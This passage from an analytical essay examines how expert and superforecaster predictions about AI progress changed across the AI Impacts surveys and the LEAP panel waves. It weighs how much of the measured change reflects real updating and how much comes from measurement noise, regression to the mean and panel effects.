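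The pattern disappears among the people who answered both times, for whom eight milestones moved closer and ten moved further away. Only one to ten panel members forecast each milestone, so one person can decide the result. One researcher thought in 2016 that AI would take 200 years to reach an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants, but cut that to five years in 2019. The only panel member who forecast the bestseller milestone went from 50 years to 70. Two people forecast when AI would sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups. Their combined date went from 2038 to 2405 under the team's main method, but barely moved from 2033 when the team averaged the two people's curves.

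The panel members who answered in years predicted longer waits for milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04), though the new wording might fully explain the difference. The finding that milestone forecasts moved closer while the HLMI forecast stayed the same therefore comes from comparing different groups of people, and it doesn't clearly appear among researchers who answered twice.

Other evidence suggests that researchers treat the two kinds of forecast separately. Among 266 people in the new sample, those who expected milestones early were no more likely to expect HLMI early. This may be because HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest one. A researcher can move their forecast for the bestseller milestone 25 years earlier without changing their mind about what will come last.

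### What has happened to the milestones since

By the start of 2022, AI systems had reached two of the milestones from the 2016 survey. Pluribus, built by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years earlier than the 2016 respondents had expected. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. The 2016 respondents had expected this in late 2033. Respondents in the new sample expected it in 2024, which was still about four years too late, although they answered only months before it happened.

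The 2016 forecasts were too optimistic at first, implying that AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, twice as many as it did. Since then, AI has reached many of the remaining milestones earlier than forecast. AI systems now write simple Python programs from a description, which the new sample expected in 2028, and solve Putnam problems as well as the best students. They have also proved theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, although that milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems.

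The second wave took place just before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The panel therefore shows how researchers revised their views before large language models became widely known, and it may be a poor guide to how they have revised them since.

### Views on whether HLMI would be good

Both surveys asked researchers to assume that HLMI would eventually exist and to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The team scored these outcomes from +2 to −2 and calculated each person's expected value. Among the 68 people who answered in both years, the average was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019 (p = 0.94 for the difference), about halfway between neutral and good on balance.

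This result is more informative than many null results because its margin of error is fairly small. An average shift of more than about 0.2 points in either direction would not fit the data well. Individual panel members could still have moved in opposite directions or become less certain without changing the average. The result is also compatible with a later forecast date for HLMI, because the question was about how good HLMI would be, not when it would arrive.

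### The 2022 follow-up

To extend the panel, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave returning participants the questions they had answered before, so that it could compare the same researchers over time (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). But that report includes no results for these matched respondents, and neither does the main text of the later article by Grace and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

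The earlier answers should be usable for such a comparison, at least for HLMI. AI Impacts had warned that much of the 2019 data wasn't comparable with its own because the wording had changed. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, publicly replied to Stein-Perlman that the returning researchers had received exactly the same questions as in 2016, and Stein-Perlman agreed that their data were comparable. The published questionnaire supports this for HLMI but not for the milestone questions, which had new wording and, in the fixed-years framing, new deadlines. If anyone gave HLMI forecasts in 2016, 2019 and 2022, their answers could show whether the skepticism of 2019 lasted.

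## How far did experts and superforecasters move between 2025 and 2026?

LEAP is larger than the 2019 follow-up and more recent. In its first wave, in summer 2025, panelists estimated how much AI will have affected society by the end of 2040. Wave 8 repeated the question in spring 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves. On average, they came to expect a slightly larger effect. But about a quarter of them moved by more than a full level on the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), some up and others down.

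### What one level on the scale means

The question concerns AI's "net impact on human society" compared with that of past technologies. The scale's six levels come with these examples:

| Level | Name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
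| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

Judging by the names, a technology of the century comes along about a tenth as often as a technology of the decade, and a technology of the millennium about a tenth as often as a technology of the century. Raising an expected level by one is therefore a big change of view. For example, a forecaster could go from being certain that AI will matter about as much as credit cards to being certain that it will matter about as much as electricity.

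The examples for level 9 include agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, the same two changes used to define transformative AI. So a person's combined probability for levels 9 and 10 is roughly their probability that transformative AI will have arrived and had its effect by the end of 2040.

### The average forecast rose a little

| Group | Expected level in Wave 1 | Expected level in Wave 8 | Change |
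|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and by spring 2026 they were almost exactly where the experts had been the summer before. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Members of the public hardly moved, so their gap with the experts grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81.

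A rise of 0.20 is easier to picture as a change in probabilities. Because the scale starts at 5, a person's expected level is also

$$E = 5 + \sum_{k=6}^{10} P(\text{level } k \text{ or higher})$$

The sum adds the five probabilities that AI reaches at least level 6, at least level 7, and so on up to level 10. A rise of 0.20 in the sum means that each probability rose by an average of four percentage points. For superforecasters, the average rise was about eight points.

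Experts' average probabilities show roughly where those points went. The 2025 figures come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the project's white paper, and the 2026 figures come from the institute's report on Wave 8.

| AI's impact by the end of 2040 | Experts in 2025 | Experts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or lower | 37% | 30% |
| Level 8 | 31% | 35% |
| Level 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% |

The 2025 column includes experts who didn't come back for Wave 8, so a difference of a point or two may mean little. Still, the biggest change is at the bottom of the scale, where experts now think it less likely that AI will matter only as much as the credit card or the VCR. Their probability that its effect will at least match that of the Industrial Revolution rose by only about three points. Superforecasters put that probability at 31.5% in 2026.

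The levels that people considered most probable shifted more visibly. Among matched experts, the share who gave level 8 their highest probability grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 (38%) in 2025 to level 8 (43%) in 2026. These figures may exaggerate the change, since a tiny shift in probability can switch a person's most probable level. They also don't show which levels people favored before they switched to level 8. Some probably moved up from level 7, but any experts who moved down from level 9 or 10 would also have added to the total.

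### A quarter of the panel made large revisions

Of the 264 matched respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

Since LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, at least 204 of the 264 were experts, and the average rise for both groups together must have been between 0.20 and 0.24 levels. That seems small for a panel in which a quarter of the members made large revisions. The average depends on three groups:

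$$\text{net change} = 0.15\,a - 0.11\,b + 0.74\,c$$

Here $a$ is the average rise among those who rose a long way, $b$ is the average fall among those who fell a long way, and $c$ is the average change among everyone else. The institute's post doesn't include these three numbers. If $a$ and $b$ were both 1.5, the large rises would add 0.225 to the overall average and the large falls would subtract 0.165, for a net rise of 0.06. Everyone else would then need to have risen by about 0.22 on average to bring the total to 0.22.

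Most of the net increase is much more likely to have come from people who moved a little, with the large revisions largely canceling out, than all of it from the large rises. If the other 74% didn't move on average, and people with large falls dropped by only just over one level, those with large rises would have needed to rise by about 2.2 levels on average. Because the scale stops at 10, they would have had to start no higher than 7.8 on average and end up close to certain that AI will rival the rise of humans.

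Even if the other 74% had given the same answers both times, the gross change would be more than 0.26 levels, which is already larger than the net change. If large revisions averaged 1.5 levels and everyone else moved by an average of 0.3 levels in either direction, the gross change would be about 0.6 levels, nearly three times the net change.

The institute's post gives no margins of error for the averages, but these shares allow a rough estimate. If individual changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would have to be about 0.9 levels for a quarter of the panel to move more than one level. With at least 204 experts, the standard error of their average change would be about 0.06, so their rise of 0.20 is probably not due to chance in who answered. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 also looks too large to be chance, even with 60 people or fewer. But the difference between the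 two rises is only about one and a half times its standard error, so superforecasters may not have been more ready than experts to change their minds.

### The shift is small compared with experts' disagreements

LEAP's white paper separates two reasons why a set of forecasts can be spread out. Each forecaster is unsure, and forecasters disagree with one another. If $X$ is the outcome and $i$ is a forecaster picked at random, the total variance is

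$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid i)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[X \mid i]\big)$$

The first term is the average uncertainty within each person's forecast, and the second measures how far apart people's average forecasts are. Across all the questions on which panelists could express their uncertainty, the LEAP team found that 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them. The balance differs somewhat by question, with disagreement making up 47% of the variance in forecasts of the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and 59% in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales that year.

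The overall split allows only a rough comparison, because it isn't specific to the TRS question. Experts' average probabilities in Wave 8 have a variance of about 1.3. If about half of that came from disagreement, experts' expected levels would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The experts' average rise of 0.20 would then be a quarter of that standard deviation, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 about half.

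The panel as a whole came to expect a bit more from AI between 2025 and 2026, but that change is small compared with the disagreement among experts. Two experts picked at random would typically differ by about 0.9 levels, more than four times as much as the average moved in nine months.

The standard deviation of individual changes, about 0.9 levels, is slightly larger than the estimated spread between experts. Many panelists' 2026 answers must have been nearly as far from their own earlier answers as from another random panelist's, although some of that distance may be noise.

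### A larger impact is not an earlier arrival

The institute repeated a question about AI's impact by a fixed date, 2040, although the title of its post refers to AI timelines. An expert could move their date for human-level AI from 2065 to 2050 without changing their TRS forecast, because both years come after 2040. Another could keep the same date but raise their TRS forecast because businesses were adopting existing AI faster than expected.

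A higher level of impact does not mean a better outcome. Wave 8 also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About 70% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters were more hopeful than experts, although they expected a slightly smaller impact.

Wave 8 did include a question about arrival, but LEAP was asking it for the first time. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also gave the year in which they expect that to happen, if it does. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

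- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that it will happen. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

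Experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050 if the panel agrees on AGI this century, but they also give a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the median answers together gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people.

Experts gave an average probability of 35% that AI will reach at least level 9 by the end of 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that some experts think AI could transform society before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists.

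Wave 8 doesn't show whether LEAP's experts now expect AGI sooner than they did before. To find out, the institute will have to ask them again using the full definition. A footnote in its post summarizes the milestone as outperforming "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

The next two waves were about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered dangers such as cybercrime and democratic backsliding. Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. These figures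 compare two scenarios within one survey and don't show whether anyone changed their forecast. Neither post presents a repeated question, so the TRS is the only question for which LEAP's posts up to Wave 10 report how the same people changed their forecasts.

### What panelists' written reasons reveal

The institute's post on Wave 8 reports how far panelists moved but doesn't explain why. The white paper's analysis of Wave 1 shows what the original forecasts were based on, and so where a change of mind might have started.

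Panelists disagreed about the present as well as the future. Most of those who gave high forecasts thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6. Many thought it had reached level 7, and some argued for level 8 in advanced economies, citing AI's effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. Those who gave low forecasts often put AI at level 5 or 6 and saw it as little more than an extension of the internet. One compared it to "a super-Google search" that still depends entirely on the information people give it. One of these panelists who began using more capable AI systems over the next nine months might have raised their forecast a lot without becoming more optimistic about progress after 2026.

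They also disagreed about how quickly AI will spread. Many high forecasters pointed out that people were adopting AI faster than earlier technologies. Low forecasters replied that limits on energy, chips and production capacity would slow adoption, and that the highest levels would also require political and economic institutions to change. One estimated that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and that computers took about 25 years to have their effect. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, those delays would end in 2037 and 2047, on either side of the 2040 deadline. A panelist who switched from one precedent to the other could therefore change their forecast by a level or more without any new evidence about AI.

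Forecasters who gave high estimates also argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it adds to human intelligence, may surpass it, and can help improve itself. Several doubters asked what benefits AI would bring ordinary people, such as better and cheaper health care. Nine months of news could do little to settle either argument.

Forecasters gave these explanations to support their forecasts, so they don't show why a forecast changed. Someone who cites rapid adoption in Wave 8 may have thought the same in Wave 1. Researchers would need to compare each person's explanations from the two waves, or ask people whose forecasts changed what had changed their minds.

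### A question about other panelists' opinions

Another Wave 1 question led to a public dispute about what LEAP's numbers mean. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human minds, for example by writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality when 2030 ended. On average, experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

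The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, with experts giving a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a forecast of how people will vote isn't a probability. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects colleagues to disagree about what they have seen, with 20% choosing slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid. The panelist should then answer 20% for rapid progress, despite thinking it has no chance of happening. The expected vote share and the probability would be the same only in special cases, for example if everyone were sure to agree in 2030 and forecasters answered with the average share they expected.

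The institute asked in this way because it pays prizes for accuracy and no official statistic will record which scenario came true, so it planned to use a vote of the panel as the outcome. After the criticism, it revised the white paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The correction also affects a comparison between groups. The public's average answer for rapid progress was 26%, compared with 14% for superforecasters, and the white paper counted this as one of the few cases where the public expected faster progress than experts. The difference may show only that the public had different expectations of how the panel would vote. On the TRS question, the public expected less from AI than either of the other groups.

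Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less had no scenario of their own. A coauthor of the white paper replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

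Neither objection applies to the TRS result. Panelists gave their own probabilities for AI's impact rather than forecasting anyone else's opinion, and the levels go as low as the impact of a brand of windshield wipers. The AGI question involves other panelists, but respondents estimated the probability that a majority will agree, so the institute can properly report 80% as a probability. That figure is the probability that the panel will recognize AGI, which could happen some time after AGI arrives.

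The TRS question has a different weakness. Panelists have to decide for themselves how much social change would put AI on the same level as electricity. Differences between panelists' standards don't affect the comparison if each person applies the same standard in both waves. But if someone's standard changes, their forecast can move by a level even though they still expect the same things to happen by 2040.

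## How much of the measured change could be noise?

A panelist can give a different answer nine months later without changing their mind. They may have hurried the first time, read the levels of the scale a little differently, or typed 30% when 20% would have felt just as right. Survey researchers call this variation *measurement error*, or noise. In principle, it could account for all of LEAP's large revisions, though not easily for the rise in the average.

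### Every measured change contains two errors

The simplest model treats each answer as a belief plus an error. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are a person's beliefs in the two waves and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the errors, then

$$\text{measured change} = (T_2 - T_1) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$$

Lasting quirks drop out of the subtraction. Someone who always reads "technology of the century" generously does so in both waves, and a question format that makes everyone's dates later does so both times, as long as each person keeps the same format. Random errors don't drop out. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of $e$, their variances add:

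$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1) = e^2 + e^2 = 2e^2$$

The difference between a person's two answers therefore has a standard deviation of $e\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4 times the error in a single answer. A survey can be accurate enough to measure people's views and still be unreliable for identifying who has changed their mind.

### What noise alone could do to the LEAP results

Suppose that none of the 264 matched LEAP panelists changed their beliefs, and that the errors in their expected levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels in each wave. The differences between waves would then have a standard deviation of 0.89 levels. One level is 1.13 times that, so 26% of the panel would appear to have made a large revision, meaning one of more than one level. The Forecasting Research Institute observed the same share.

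This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the error in LEAP's answers. An error of 0.63 levels is large, equivalent to a panelist moving 31 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9 for no reason. It may still be plausible, because the median expert spends about eight minutes on each LEAP question, and this one requires six probabilities about the year 2040 and a written explanation.

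Smaller errors would leave room for real changes of mind. Each row of this table would produce the same 26%:

| Standard deviation of the error in each answer | Large revisions from error alone | Standard deviation of real changes needed to reach 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 0% | 0.89 levels |
| 0.3 levels | 2% | 0.78 levels |
| 0.4 levels | 8% | 0.68 levels |
| 0.5 levels | 16% | 0.54 levels |
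| 0.63 levels | 26% | 0 levels |

We can't use the share of people who made large revisions to distinguish between these rows, or to rule out a panel in which most members answer carefully and a few answer almost at random. The imbalance between rises and falls doesn't help much either. Roughly 40 people moved up by more than a level and 29 moved down by more than a level, but a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five if each direction were equally likely.

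### How consistent are people's probabilities?

*Test-retest reliability* measures how closely people's answers agree when researchers repeat a question and nothing relevant has changed. Some of the best evidence on how reliably people state probabilities comes from surveys about how long they expect to live. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2016) compares two surveys of the same Dutch household panel, which respondents answered a median of one week apart. Both surveys asked people for their chance of living to ages such as 75 or 85.

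The correlations between people's two answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the respondent's sex and the age they were asked about reaching. Only about a fifth of the pairs were identical. Among men judging their chance of reaching 75, the published figures imply that the difference between the two answers had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. People who rated their health the same in both surveys were no more consistent than the rest, so news about their health can't explain much of the difference. The surveys used different scales, 0 to 100 in one and 0 to 10 in the other, which probably lowered the agreement somewhat.

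Reliability can be converted into an error. If $\rho$ is the reliability and $s$ is the standard deviation of answers across people, then

$$e = s\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

LEAP experts' expected levels seem to have a standard deviation of about 0.8. If their answers were as reliable as the Dutch ones, each would contain an error of 0.45 to 0.55 levels, and noise alone would make 12% to 20% of the panel appear to have made a large revision. For noise to produce the full 26%, reliability would have to be only 0.38, well below anything in the Dutch surveys. That suggests noise accounts for a good part of the movement but not all of it. The conclusion is fragile, though, because 0.8 is a rough estimate. If the true standard deviation were 1.0, a reliability of 0.61 would be enough for noise to produce the full 26%.

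LEAP's panelists could be more or less consistent than Dutch householders. More educated people gave less noisy answers in de Bresser's data, which suggests the experts would be more consistent. But people know a lot about their own health and their parents' lifespans, and nobody has comparable experience of AI in 2040. Reliability varies by topic. Kézdi and Shapiro describe people's expectations about their own retirement, which they plan and partly control, as highly reliable.

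De Bresser also separated lasting differences between people from movements specific to one year. Lasting differences made up about 90% of the variation that age, income, health and similar traits couldn't explain, and they correlated at 0.87 across the two surveys. The year-specific movements correlated at only 0.03, or 0.24 in a model that allowed for rounding. If someone seemed more hopeful than usual in one 2012 survey, the other survey from the same month hardly reflected it. That may be because people's beliefs about their lifespans changed little between 2011 and 2012. Nine months of AI news probably gave LEAP's panelists more to react to.

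### Noise in geopolitical forecasts

Forecasting tournaments provide a different kind of estimate. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analyzed forecasts from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was whether a country would become an official candidate for European Union membership by a certain date.

In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals, $Z^*$, is above zero. A forecaster sees some of the signals, misreads others, and arrives at an impression, $Z$. The model divides that impression into three parts:

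$$\text{bias} = \mathrm{E}[Z] - \mathrm{E}[Z^*] \qquad \text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*) \qquad \text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

Bias is a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change. Information is the part of the variation in a person's forecasts that correlates with what happens, and noise is the rest. For example, if someone predicting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads learns the result of one toss, their forecast varies because of information. If they instead hear the result of an unrelated toss and mistake it for one of the two, their forecast varies just as much, but all of that variation is noise.

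The researchers estimated these quantities 30 days before each question was settled:

| Forecasters | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Teams with training | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Noise was about three times as large as information for untrained individuals, but less than half as large for superforecasters. Satopää and colleagues calculate that removing all the noise would cut forecasters' errors by about half, measured by the average squared gap between probability and outcome. A tutorial in probability reduced noise, and they suspect it helped people turn vague hunches such as "a distinct possibility" into numbers. Forecasters must do the same to answer the Technological Richter Scale question.

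These figures can't be converted into levels on that scale, and they cover more than inconsistency. A forecaster who wrongly raises the odds of war whenever oil prices rise adds noise to the model but would give the same answer if asked again next week. Still, the differences between groups suggest that if noise produced most of LEAP's large revisions, superforecasters should have made fewer of them than experts. The institute's post gives one combined figure for the two groups, so this remains untested.

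### Why the rise in the average needs another explanation

Independent errors push some people up and others down, so they nearly cancel in an average. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that this cancellation is almost the only reason simple averaging makes forecasts more accurate. If all the individual movement in LEAP were noise, the chance of the average shifting as much as it did would be less than one in a thousand.

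Something must have pushed many panelists in the same direction, most obviously a change of belief, but a shared error could also do it. In the Dutch surveys, for example, men aged 65 to 73 put their chance of living to 85 at 41% on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and at 53% on a scale from 0 to 10. The same men answered both versions, usually in the same month, so the format rather than their beliefs probably accounts for most of the gap. LEAP repeated its question, which should prevent this kind of shift. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges that showing all panelists the same background information makes their forecasts less independent, so errors may not cancel completely.

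Taking part in the panel could also have moved everyone's forecasts in the same direction. Kim and Binder (2023) found a large effect of this kind, known as panel conditioning, in surveys of households' inflation expectations. People who had answered before generally expected lower inflation than newcomers and were less uncertain, especially if they had been very uncertain at first. Apparently the questions prompted them to find out about inflation between waves.

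If LEAP's monthly surveys prompt panelists to read about AI, and what they read impresses them, the panel's average will rise more than that of experts outside it. There are two reasons to doubt that this explains much of the rise. Experts follow AI anyway, and the members of the public on the panel, who presumably had the most to learn, moved the least. A direct test would be to ask newly recruited experts and long-standing members the same question in the same month and compare their answers. This test may become more important because the LEAP team plans to tell panelists how accurate their earlier forecasts were, which could change their later answers.

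Conditioning also affects the spread of individual changes. Practice may make later answers more careful, and people who remember an old answer may stick to it. Both effects would make a panel look steadier than a group of experts who had answered only twice.

### Why extreme answers tend to become milder

Imagine a panel whose average expected level is 7.9, whose answers have a reliability of 0.6, and in which nobody changes their mind. Some members give very high answers in the first wave. A few of them really do expect that much from AI, but others expect somewhat less and happened to make an upward error. In the second wave, those errors are as likely to be downward as upward, so the group's average falls. The expected second answer is

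$$\text{panel average} + \rho \times (\text{first answer} - \text{panel average})$$

Although no one's beliefs have changed, people who first answered 9.4 will average $7.9 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 8.8$ the next time, and people who first answered 6.4 will average 7.0. An analyst might wrongly conclude that enthusiasts and skeptics have both moderated their views by 0.6 levels.

*Reliability*, by Revelle and Condon, lists *regression to the mean* among the artifacts of unreliable measurement. People picked for their extreme answers in the first wave will tend to give milder answers in the second, so the panel will seem to have converged. If the analyst instead picks people with extreme answers in the second wave, their first answers will tend to be milder, and the panel will seem to have polarized. The same data can't show both, so neither pattern is evidence of a change of mind.

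Regression to the mean matters for any claim that skeptics update more than enthusiasts, and for striking individual cases, such as the researcher in the 2019 panel who cut a 200-year forecast for the Putnam Competition to five years. But it doesn't explain why LEAP's superforecasters raised their forecasts more than its experts did. They started lower as a group, but the team had recruited them for their forecasting records rather than their low answers, so there was no reason for their errors in the first wave to be mostly downward.

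Researchers can avoid the problem if they sort people by something other than the answers they use to measure change. With three waves, for instance, they can identify skeptics from the first wave and measure how the skeptics' forecasts changed between the second and the third.

### Rounding and dropout

Most people round their probabilities. De Bresser's model suggests that, even on the scale from 0 to 100, 47% of the answers were rounded to multiples of 10 and another 33% to multiples of 5. Only 4% were precise to the nearest point.

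Rounding hides small changes. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% will report 20% both times if their belief goes from 21% to 24%, so the share of people who seem not to have moved is too high. Occasionally rounding exaggerates a small change instead, turning a move from 24% to 26% into a jump from 20% to 30%. It has little effect on large revisions. If a LEAP panelist rounds each of the six probabilities to the nearest 10%, the error in their expected level is typically only about 0.1 levels. Rounding to the nearest 25% could produce an error of about 0.3 levels.

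Selective dropout can bias results either way, depending on who leaves. If careless respondents leave, the remaining panel is more consistent than the original, so it understates how much individuals change their answers. De Bresser's reliability figures are probably slightly too high for a similar reason, because he excluded people whose answers were incomplete or illogical, such as those who gave themselves a better chance of living to 85 than to 80. If people leave because they have lost interest in AI and come to expect less of it, the average among matched panelists will show too large a rise. The LEAP team says it will check whether attrition is biasing its results.

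### Telling noise from change with a third wave

Researchers can't separate unreliable answers from real changes of belief with only two waves, because both lower the correlation between waves, but they can with three under certain assumptions. *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (Heise, 1969) introduced the method, which relies on real changes accumulating while random errors do not. If people's beliefs are drifting, their first and third answers should agree less than their first and second, whereas the longer gap makes no difference if their answers are merely noisy.

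Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2, and let $s_{12}$ be the *stability*, the correlation between the underlying beliefs. Noise weakens each observed correlation by the factor $\rho$, so

$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12} \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23} \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

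The stability between the first two waves is then $r_{13}/r_{23}$. Here are three imaginary panels that look identical after two waves:

| $r_{12}$ | $r_{23}$ | $r_{13}$ | Reliability | Stability from wave 1 to wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

All the individual movement in the top row is noise. The movement is real in the bottom row, where the answers contain no noise, and the middle panel has some of each. Stability can be 1.00 even when people change their minds, because shared shifts don't affect correlations. If all the panelists raised their forecasts by half a level, stability would still be 1.00.

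Heise's method assumes that answers are equally reliable in every wave, which fails if panelists get better with practice. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* illustrates this method and a later one by Wiley and Wiley, which instead assumes that the size of the error stays constant. Errors must also be independent, which they aren't if people repeat an answer they remember. And the change from wave 2 to wave 3 must depend only on people's views in wave 2, not on their earlier views.

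That last assumption is doubtful for AI forecasts. If someone changes their forecast after seeing an impressive new model and later returns to their old view, $r_{13}$ will be too high, and the formula will count a real change of mind as noise. Someone who updates slowly and keeps moving in the same direction has the opposite effect. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor violations can produce a large bias, and that the estimates are imprecise when beliefs are unstable. For the middle panel in the table, 264 people would give a reliability of 0.80 with a margin of error of about ±0.15. With the 49 people in the 2019 follow-up, the margin would be about ±0.35, too wide to be of much use.

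### Asking again after a week or two

LEAP could get an answer sooner by repeating the question with a random part of the panel a week or two after a regular wave. Few people will have changed their minds about 2040 in that time, so nearly all the differences between the two answers would be noise. If they had a standard deviation of 0.6 levels, researchers could subtract that variance from the variance of the nine-month changes:

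$$\sqrt{0.89^2 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.66$$

Real changes in belief would then have a standard deviation of about two thirds of a level, and noise would make up a little under half of the variance in individual changes. Eighty panelists would be enough to estimate the noise to within roughly 16%. LEAP's usual pay for experts works out to about $30 per question, so this would cost around $2,400.

Memory is the main difficulty with a retest, since panelists who repeat a remembered answer will seem more reliable than they are. Placing the question among new ones and not showing people their earlier answers would help. News can also change panelists' views, even within a week or two. For example, a retest that straddled METR's announcement during Wave 8 would have mixed noise with any changes in view that the announcement caused.

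## Do forecasters change their minds when they hear one another's arguments?

A retest works best when panelists learn nothing new between their two answers. Other projects instead show forecasters the arguments of people who disagree with them, then ask the same question again weeks or months later. Forecasters disagree especially widely about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and hearing the other side's arguments has done little to bring their forecasts closer.

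### Anonymous rounds of forecasting

One long-established approach is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation originally developed for forecasting. A facilitator collects each expert's answer, often with reasons, sends everyone an anonymous summary and asks for new answers. Anonymity gives experts less reason to defer to a famous colleague and lets them change their answers without embarrassment.

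Whether this makes a group more accurate depends on who revises. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 40, and five people answer 38, 42, 45, 70 and 90, for an average of 57. If the two highest move halfway toward the middle answer of 45, the average falls to 50. But if the correct answer is 90, the same revisions make the group less accurate, because the only person who was right moves away from the correct answer.

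In a 1996 experiment, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that the people whose first forecasts were most accurate tended to change them least, which helps a panel. People who received other members' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics, but when they did change, they tended to become more accurate. Fergus Bolger and Wright later drew on social psychology to warn that panelists may also move toward the majority, or toward whoever seems most confident, regardless of the quality of the argument.

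Researchers can't yet check whether revisions to forecasts about AI in 2100 were improvements. They can only see who changed their forecasts and ask why, and some Delphi studies don't allow even that. For *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), a different work from the 2019 panel's paper, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked 15 experts which questions the field should study, and 12 of them then rated the combined list. Because the two rounds asked for different things, comparing them couldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

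### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament covered long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and it rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning.

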